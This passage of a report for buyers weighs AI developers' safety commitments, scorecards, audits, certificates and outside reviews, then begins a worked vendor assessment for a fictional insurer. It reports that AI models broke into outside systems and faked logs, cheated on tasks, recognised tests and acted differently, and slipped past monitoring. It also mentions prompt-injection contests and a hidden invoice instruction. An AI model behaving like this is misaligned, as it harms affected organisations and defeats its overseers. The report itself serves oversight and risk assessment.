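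## Do developers keep the commitments they publish?

Customers who can't get a developer's safety commitments into a contract have to trust the developer to keep them voluntarily. The best guide to whether a developer will do so is its past conduct, but the evidence is patchy and much of it comes from the developers themselves.

It helps to ask whether the developer published each document it promised, whether it took each action it promised, and whether the action worked. Anyone can check whether a document appeared by looking at its date. Outsiders usually have only the developer's word that it took an action, and they may find out whether the action worked only after something goes wrong.

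### What the scorecards measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of whether developers keep their commitments, but it is now dated. It scores the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024, using public evidence up to December 31, 2024. The scores are based on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses.

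The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only that July, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. For 11 of the 16 companies, the researchers found no adequate evidence of any of the three measures they looked for: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff had access.

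A zero in this study can mean that a company didn't disclose its practices, not that it broke its commitment. The companies had promised to protect their model weights, but not to publish how. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Some of the companies did little model development of their own, so the commitment to protect weights hardly applied to them.

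A positive score can overstate how well a company kept its commitment. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies disclosed and ignored leaks and press reports, so a company could earn the point by describing a programme that worked badly. The study is therefore good evidence of what companies published, weaker evidence of what they did, and almost no evidence of whether those measures worked.

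The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the newest comparable scorecard. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table gives the grades of the three developers that business customers are most likely to consider. These grades come from the institute's two-page summary and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

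| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C |

These grades cover much more than whether companies kept their promises. Reviewers also considered companies' military work, for instance, and each decided how to weigh the evidence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in production. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the year's most serious incidents came to light.

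The most important finding for a customer comes from the Future of Life Institute, which reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. A count of broken promises would miss this, because a developer that withdraws a promise before it falls due hasn't broken it. A buyer should count withdrawn promises separately.

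### Lapses that developers reported themselves

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had changed its tests of how well a model works alone without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have understated what it could do.
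- Its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls posed more than minimal risk. A three-day delay hardly matters to a customer, but Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing tests makes them worse. The change may well have been sensible, but it also means that the same delay a year later would not have been listed as a shortfall.

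Anthropic has a good record of publishing what it says it will. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It has also published its general risk reports on schedule. The second came out on August 14, about six months after the first, and described the company's models as of July 15, 30 days earlier, which is the maximum gap allowed.

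The August report itself disclosed a worse problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious requests. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors rather than Anthropic, had access to these platforms.

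Anthropic then had one of its models search the old conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but concluded that similar gaps were more likely to exist than it had thought. It also raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

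Someone who checked only whether Anthropic had published its February report, or whether it had built the filters, would have missed that the filters didn't cover every request. A bank that had recorded "Anthropic filters all requests for biological weapons" would have been wrong for most of a year, and Anthropic didn't know about the gap either.

The report covered other process failures too. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post that quotes it at length, describes agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive systems, and training data that a faulty filter had failed to remove for several generations of models. A developer can also run every test it promised but learn less from the results over time. Anthropic was less sure of its overall assessment than before, and *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that its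 most concrete tests no longer register improvements in what its models can do.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing all this, since no outsider could have found most of it. But no outside reviewer had examined the report as a whole, and Anthropic chose what to redact, so customers can't tell how complete the list is.

### Alleged breaches and official responses

The best-known allegation under California's SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity and that it was activating the associated safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities. It argued that this violated OpenAI's own framework and therefore state law.

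OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune). The company said the extra protections apply only when a model combines High cybersecurity ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

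The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it doesn't appear to have announced an outcome. A customer should record this as a disputed allegation. The case also shows that customers may learn how a developer reads an unclear clause too late to ask about it before a model is announced. OpenAI published its reading in the same document that announced the model.

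A second dispute followed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Several safety experts said the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The founder of the Midas Project agreed, on a plain reading of the definition, but acknowledged that it left room for argument about how serious the flaws had to be.

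OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the level. It later placed Astra at Critical, but by its account Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, so that decision doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI did act in August, with new security controls that it expected to add about 20% on average to the computing needed for parts of its training (Fortune, 2026).

Evidence of late system cards is thinner. The minor news site gentic.news describes a complaint that Anthropic published its safety analysis of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, after some outsiders already had access. The claim needs better support before it goes into a vendor file. But a buyer can check any model for this problem by comparing the system card's date with the date the first customers got access, which may be earlier than the public launch.

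California doesn't appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 so far, but this is poor evidence that developers have kept their commitments, because official enforcement has barely begun. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The FTC's inquiry is still open. At a hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

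### Did incident reporting work in the summer of 2026?

Within a few weeks in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened while the companies were testing how well the models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The table shows how long each company took to notice and disclose its incidents.

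| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July 2026, after warning signs in May | Hugging Face | July 21; full report on August 26 |
| Three incidents at Anthropic | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on July 23 and 24 | July 30 |
| A fourth incident at Anthropic | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | In a later account of all four |

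OpenAI's internal detection did poorly. According to a letter from Casar (2026), a member of Congress, a team there noticed the models communicating in unauthorised ways in late May, but nobody escalated it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

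OpenAI kept its promise to publish a technical report, releasing it alongside *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* on August 26, about five weeks after the first disclosure. However, Mission Local reported that the outside researchers who investigated had agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. It also cited a Reuters report linking OpenAI to another incident, in May, that the company hadn't disclosed.

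Anthropic found its first three incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and told the affected organisations within three days of identifying the incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. A fourth incident went undetected for about seven months until Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

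The legal duty to report incidents contributed almost nothing. California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the law's narrow definition of an incident and its exclusion of this kind of safety test. A lawyer could question whether the exclusion applies, because the models had faked some of their activity logs and the law exempts deception only in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing hacking. To be reportable, though, the deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

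The developers may have kept the literal terms of their reporting promises, even though the public learned about the incidents mostly from Hugging Face's announcement and the companies' voluntary disclosures. OpenAI's compliance framework commits it to tell the authorities when the law requires it, and in California's view the law didn't require it here. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, called in August for the law to go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead over competitors.

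Voluntary disclosure was still useful, because OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar failures, but it depends on what a company chooses to reveal. Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't released its logs or fully answered most of his questions, including whether it could confirm there had been only three incidents. Two days before his letter, Anthropic had described changes to its testing and plans for an independent review in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

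The model a customer uses may not behave the same way. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked these actions, and that the tests ran on systems with no access to customer data. Casar objects that outsiders can't check the claim about safeguards without the logs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises businesses that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is real.

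### What a buyer can infer about a vendor

Counting admitted failures is a bad way to compare vendors, because it rewards those that don't look for failures or don't disclose them. A more useful comparison covers how long a problem lasted, who found it, how soon the people affected heard about it and what the vendor changed afterwards. Anthropic took eleven months to find the gap in its filters, which is poor, but it took only days to notify the organisations its models had broken into.

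A buyer can reasonably expect Anthropic to publish its next risk report on time, by mid-February 2027, but can't infer that a particular safeguard covers every way of accessing the model. If the safeguard matters to the decision, the buyer should ask which users, platforms and internal uses it doesn't cover, and how Anthropic would notice if the safeguard stopped working.

OpenAI has shown that it will delay a model and publish a detailed account of a serious incident, at least after the incident has become public. It has also relied on its own reading of an ambiguous clause. A buyer who depends on a clause in OpenAI's framework should therefore get the company's interpretation of it in writing before it releases its next model.

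The public record supports fewer conclusions about Google DeepMind. KQED noted in July that the company had disclosed no similar incident, but that this didn't mean none had occurred. An accurate entry in a vendor file would therefore be "no public evidence found" rather than "no incidents." A clean record means even less for a company like Mistral, which has published no safety framework and so has made few commitments of this kind.

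Most software suppliers that build on these models have no public record. The hospital can read about Anthropic's failures in some detail, but it will have to ask the maker of its transcription tool whether a safeguard has ever been switched off by mistake.

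## What can certificates, audits and outside tests confirm?

Software vendors often answer safety questions with a certificate or an audit report. Either is better evidence than a questionnaire answer, because someone outside the company has checked something. But most of these checks don't cover whether a model is safe, and their value depends on who paid for them and what the vendor let the examiner see.

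### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a vendor's controls over its systems and data, such as how the vendor removes access when an employee leaves. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. The vendor chooses and pays the firm, which reads internal records, interviews staff and tests a sample of the controls.

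A Type 1 report covers only whether the controls were well designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, which makes it much more useful. Buyers normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the full report. The list of exceptions is the part most worth reading, because an auditor who checked the accounts of 25 former employees might have found two still active and still given a favourable opinion.

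Vendors often leave their own suppliers out of the report. The report on the hospital's transcription tool may exclude both the cloud platform and Anthropic, so the hospital would need separate reports on them. Reports also go out of date. If the audit period ended in March, the vendor may offer a "bridge letter" for the months since, but this is only the vendor's own statement that nothing important has changed.

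None of the criteria concern weapons tests, capability thresholds or whether an agent follows instructions. "Processing integrity" means that a system processes data as the vendor intended, not that a model's answers are accurate. A vendor that never promised accurate answers could probably pass even if its chatbot makes things up.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

An ISO 42001 certificate confirms that a company has an AI management system, meaning a set of roles, rules and routines for deciding how to develop or use AI. The company pays an outside certifier, which reads its policies, interviews staff and samples its records. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier does a shorter check each year.

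The certifier doesn't have to test a model. Suppose a company's rules require a bias test before each release. The company runs the test, finds that its recruitment model marks down older applicants, records the result and has the right manager accept the risk. The certifier could well conclude that the management system worked as designed, even though the model is biased.

Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certification in January 2025. That May, an eleven-month gap began in its filters against biological weapons, and it eventually covered 133 million contractor conversations, according to The Next Web. The gap is consistent with the certificate, since a management system is meant to find and correct failures and Anthropic did eventually find this one. But a buyer who had taken the certificate as proof that the filters worked would have been wrong.

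ISO 42001 contains no thresholds for dangerous abilities, so it gives a certifier nothing to compare with the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes such certifications on its Transparency Hub as "independent validation of our risk frameworks", which a reader could easily take to mean that a certifier had approved those thresholds.

The scope statement on a certificate defines what the certifier examined. A typical one might read:

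> **Illustrative scope statement:** The AI management system for the development and support of the ExampleScribe transcription service, operated by Example Ltd from its Leeds office, in accordance with Statement of Applicability version 2.

A buyer should compare each part with what it is buying. Example Ltd has to be the company that will sign the contract, and ExampleScribe has to be the product the buyer will use. This certificate wouldn't cover a new appointment-booking agent from the same company. The Statement of Applicability lists the controls the company applies and its reasons for leaving others out, so the buyer should ask for a copy. The certificate should carry the mark of an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, which checks the certifiers.

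If the toolmaker sends Anthropic's certificate instead of its own, the hospital has learned nothing about how the toolmaker manages AI.

Newer standards for AI agents add technical testing. For example, AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, requires repeated tests of the agent itself, such as attempts to make it leak data, as well as a review of the vendor's policies. The vendor pays for these too. Many vendors won't have this certificate yet. A buyer who is offered one should ask when the agent was last tested and which version was tested.

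### Government testing

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so neither depends on a developer's fees. Both have tested Anthropic's models. They can test for abilities that few businesses could safely check, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. But they generally need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and they don't approve models for sale.

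Government testing can also be interrupted. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that some agents in one of the institute's hacking tests used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. AISI reported this in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around October 1, after tightening control of internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran.

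OpenAI released Astra on September 3, during the pause, so a buyer shouldn't assume that AISI had run all its usual cyber tests on that model. When a vendor says that a government has tested its model, the buyer should ask which version the government tested, for which dangers, and when.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

Reviewers of a risk report check the developer's reasoning and evidence, and may not test the model at all. METR, the non-profit that helped start the practice of publishing safety frameworks, has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports.

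The first review shows why a buyer should read past the conclusion. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with too few people and questions that weren't detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A vendor could truthfully say that METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment without mentioning that METR found the report's evidence inadequate.

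Reviewers also work under different terms. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had access to the model for ten business days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. METR explains these terms at the top of each document, and a buyer should read them before the findings.

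### METR's review of Anthropic's AI research

METR's most thorough work on Anthropic is its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, 2026. It covers the part of the August report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The review came out of a longer investigation, for which METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They saw a private version of the risk report and a good deal of internal data, but they did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

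The central question was whether Anthropic had crossed its policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. The policy defines a doubling as one year of progress that Anthropic would expect to take two years without significant help from AI.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's early indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

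The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. METR considered it an understatement because "less than 2" could also mean 1.2, and "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because the threshold is exactly two, and crossing it can require Anthropic to get an outside review.

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, this was a close call, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

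METR's own estimate is also uncertain. For October, it put Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. A customer should therefore not record 1.97 as an established measurement of Anthropic's rate of progress.

Readers of the public risk report couldn't see how close the estimate was to two, or that Anthropic thought it might have passed that level. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also leaves out much of the evidence. The evaluators say Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also cover METR's analysis of what might slow the research down.

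Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and publishing the details could well have worsened the race between developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers have to trust its judgment on the rest.

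Some reviews involve much less redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Buyers should look for a statement like this in any outside review, because without one they can't tell whether important evidence is missing.

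### Public benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Universities, non-profits and companies create benchmarks, and anyone who pays for access to a model can usually run one without the developer's agreement. This makes benchmarks one of the few kinds of evidence that cover many vendors in the same way.

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat at tasks, for example by making a check pass without doing the work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) covers 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

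| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The comparison between the two Google models matters most to a procurement team. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although both come from the same company, with the same safety framework. If a bank approved "Google" as a vendor after reading about Neon, its staff could then use Flash because it was cheaper or faster. The approval should therefore name the model version, and a switch to another version should lead to new checks, even if the same developer made it.

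The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to ignore, but the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is a weaker reason to choose OpenAI over Anthropic, because there were only 25 scenarios and a different selection could change the order. The rates also don't predict how often an agent will cheat on a customer's own work, which may offer fewer opportunities to cheat or use different tools and instructions.

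Gray Swan sells both testing and protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It also runs contests in which people attack models to find weaknesses. According to its *Latest News* page, one contest on prompt injection involved 464 attackers, 13 leading models and more than 272,000 attacks, and no model resisted them all. That result is from March 2026 and is older than several of the models in the table. It still gives buyers reason to limit what an agent can do, even if they choose a well-known developer.

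### What tests can miss

Benchmark scores can be too high because agents cheat on the benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used a tool to search records of past tests for agents that had used information they weren't supposed to have. A coding agent might, for instance, find the published solution to a software fault instead of working one out. People checked each case the tool flagged, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed others. NIST expects the problem to grow if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

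In the December 2025 talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou argued that most security benchmarks use a fixed list of attacks, while a real attacker tries something else when the first attempt fails. A model can therefore score well and still be easy to manipulate. Zou also reported that between 15% and 50% of successful attacks worked on other models too, so a company's backup model may share a weakness with its main one.

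The evidence is weaker still when models suspect a test, because they may behave better than they would in real work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. OpenAI has also reported that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

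Monitoring agents as they work can make up for some of this, but it is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A vendor's statement that it monitors its agents is therefore weaker evidence than it was a year ago, unless the vendor can also say how often the monitor catches misbehaviour in tests.

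### The customer's own tests

A customer's own tests are the only evidence on this list that is about the customer's own work. The customer pays for them and can use its own documents, settings and staff, but it can't see inside the model or try every attack. A hospital can test whether its transcription tool confuses the names of two drugs, but it can't establish, and shouldn't try to establish, whether the underlying model would help someone make a weapon.

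Small tests prove less than people tend to think. Suppose the hospital runs 300 recorded consultations through the tool and finds no serious errors. If the tool's true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 consultations would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. At 200 consultations a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly two serious errors a day. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases tested gives roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible.

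This calculation works only if the recordings resemble the hospital's real consultations. If they are all clear recordings of native speakers, the result doesn't apply to a noisy emergency department. For agents, the test data and connected tools should also look real, because the model can detect a test from inconsistencies in them. The results apply only to the version the hospital tested.

### Which evidence supports which claim?

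The table ranks the types of evidence separately for each claim because no type is best for every claim. Tests are generally better at proving that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, because someone else might succeed with a method the testers didn't try. For the same reason, none of the evidence supports a general claim that a model is safe.

| Claim | Best evidence | Second best | Little or no support |
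|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's security controls worked over the past year | SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers the service | SOC 2 Type 1 report | Benchmark scores |
| The vendor has a process for managing AI risks | ISO 42001 certificate with the right scope | The vendor's published policies | SOC 2 report |
| The developer's account of severe risks is fair | Outside review with access to unredacted evidence | Outside review of the public report | ISO 42001 certificate |
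| A model version has a particular dangerous ability | Government or other outside tests of that version | The developer's own tests in the system card | Any certificate |
| One model version cheats less than another | A public benchmark that tested both in the same way | Each developer's own figures | The developer's reputation |
| The tool is accurate enough for the customer's work | The customer's own tests | A public benchmark of similar work | Government tests for severe risks |

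## How is a frontier AI vendor assessed, step by step?

An assessment uses certificates, test results and published commitments to decide whether one organisation should use one model for one job. It takes ten steps:

1. Define the use and the harm it could cause.
2. Set the depth of the review.
3. Identify every company in the supply chain.
4. Collect documents, with their dates and versions.
5. Extract the commitments that matter for the use.
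6. Grade the evidence for each one.
7. Find the gaps.
8. Add the customer's own controls.
9. Decide.
10. Set the events that will trigger a new review.

A team that starts at step 4 because documents are easy to ask for tends to assess whatever the vendor has published. Those documents may have little to do with what could go wrong.

### What official guidance requires of the customer

Any organisation can use NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A customer that follows it has policies for the risks of other companies' AI and a contingency process in case a high-risk third-party system fails. The customer also documents its own controls over third-party components and tests the system in conditions similar to real use. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor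 for comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for "super intelligence"). Version 1.0 remains current until NIST finishes the new text.

Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, issued the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* for banks in June 2023. It isn't binding, but examiners review how banks manage their suppliers. Under the guidance, a bank should examine a supplier more closely when the activity is riskier, record what it couldn't find out, and keep monitoring the supplier after signing. The bank has the same responsibilities as if it did the work itself.

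In September 2026 the regulators proposed a shorter replacement, with comments open until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). It would give banks more freedom. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says a bank could decide that a supplier's other strengths make up for information the supplier can't share, and that examiners would give weight to the bank's "reasonable judgment".

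The proposal also changes which suppliers get the closest review. Under the 2023 guidance, a significant impact on customers is enough to make an activity critical. The proposed "higher-risk" category covers suppliers whose failure could cause a non-trivial breach of the law or material harm to the bank's finances. A bank that copied this definition into its procedure could give a light review to a tool that treats customers badly but legally, so banks should keep harm to customers as a separate test.

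The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding law and has applied to banks and most insurers since January 2025. Under Article 28, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), a financial firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for its legal duties and must keep a register of the contracts. Before signing one, it must check that the supplier is suitable, look for conflicts of interest and consider whether it would become too dependent on one company. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the firm must also tell its regulator about the planned contract and have a tested plan for leaving it.

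DORA also requires certain contract terms, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 30 DORA* reproduces. They include where the supplier will store data and its obligation to help with incidents, either free or at a price fixed in advance. For critical or important functions, the firm must also have the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

| Guidance | Customers covered | Force | Main demands on the customer |
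|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Any organisation | Voluntary | Policies on third-party AI; a plan for failures; realistic tests |
| US interagency guidance (2023) | Banks | Non-binding, but examiners review banks' practices | Review in proportion to risk; a record of what the bank couldn't learn; monitoring |
| DORA | EU financial firms, including most insurers | Law | A register of contracts; checks before signing; set contract terms; exit plans for important functions |

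None of the three deals specifically with developers' safety frameworks. The banking guidance doesn't apply to a US insurer, because state regulators oversee insurers, and neither the banking guidance nor DORA applies to a hospital. An insurer or a hospital could still use the procedure.

### The insurer's use and its harms

Suppose a Dublin insurer that sells home and motor policies wants a frontier model to draft its claims decisions. The model would read the claim file, look up the policy and draft a letter offering full or partial payment or refusing the claim. A claims handler would approve each letter. The insurer would use the model through the cloud platform where it already keeps its claims records. The insurer, its suppliers and their statements are fictional.

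The insurer first records that the AI will draft decisions on home and motor claims of up to €10,000 and will not be able to send letters or make payments. A vaguer description of the use, such as "AI for claims", could later cover automatic payments that nobody had assessed.

It then lists what could go wrong. The model could reject a valid claim, or claimants' personal details could leak. A claimant could hide text in a repair invoice that instructs the model to approve the claim. The platform could fail in the week after a storm, when claims peak.

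NIST's framework calls for an estimate of how likely and how large each harm is. A rough estimate is enough to start. If the model drafts 200 letters each working day, that is about 50,000 a year. If 1% contain a serious error and handlers catch four out of five of these, 100 letters with serious errors still go out each year. If handlers come to trust the drafts and catch only two out of five, the number rises to 300. So the insurer has as much reason to worry about how well its handlers check the drafts as about how accurate the model is.

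### How deep should the review go?

The insurer has to decide whether the tool supports a critical or important function under DORA. It treats the function as important, which means a full review and the stricter contract terms. It could argue that the tool doesn't support such a function because handlers can write the letters themselves if the model fails, but that would require keeping enough handlers, and the insurer probably assumed in its business case for the tool that it would need fewer.

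The insurer needs this review even though it already uses the cloud company for storage. The Federal Reserve guidance warns banks that prior experience with a supplier does not replace checking the specific activity. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* similarly suggests assessing suppliers by use case, according to the unofficial listing in myctrl.tools' *Govern 6*. The same model could need only a brief check if the insurer used it to draft job advertisements.

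### The supply chain and the documents

The insurer finds three companies behind what looked like one product. The cloud company hosts the model and holds the contract. The developer trains the model and decides when to retire it. A scanning company turns claimants' photographs and invoices into text for the model. Its service was bundled with the insurer's claims software, so the project team hadn't thought of the company as an AI supplier.

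The insurer records what data each company sees, what it can change without asking, and whom it would tell if something went wrong. The insurer also notices that its claims records and the model would be on the same cloud platform, so a single outage could stop the tool and prevent handlers from opening the files they need to do the work by hand. DORA requires the insurer to consider this kind of dependence before signing.

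The insurer then collects the cloud contract, the security audit reports, the developer's safety and compliance frameworks, the system card for the exact model version, and the cloud platform's data-retention terms. It saves a dated copy of each because web pages change. Marketing pages belong in the file too. Under the 2023 banking guidance, a bank may review them to check whether a supplier describes its abilities accurately.

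### Grading four vendor statements

Most of what the insurer has collected doesn't concern claims letters. The insurer reads the clauses for firm commitments and goals, keeps four statements, and gives each two grades.

The relevance grade is for how badly the insurer's use would suffer if the statement turned out to be false: 1 for little effect, 2 for some and 3 for serious harm. The evidence grade is for how well the insurer can support the statement for the service it is buying:

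- 3: a suitable outsider has checked it;
- 2: the vendor has published specific results or accepted a contract duty, but no outsider has checked it;
- 1: the vendor has only stated it;
- 0: the statement doesn't cover this service, or other evidence contradicts it.

| Vendor statement | Relevance | Evidence | Reason for the evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model security: "We protect our model weights against theft by criminal groups." | 1 | 3 | An outside security firm tested the protections this year |
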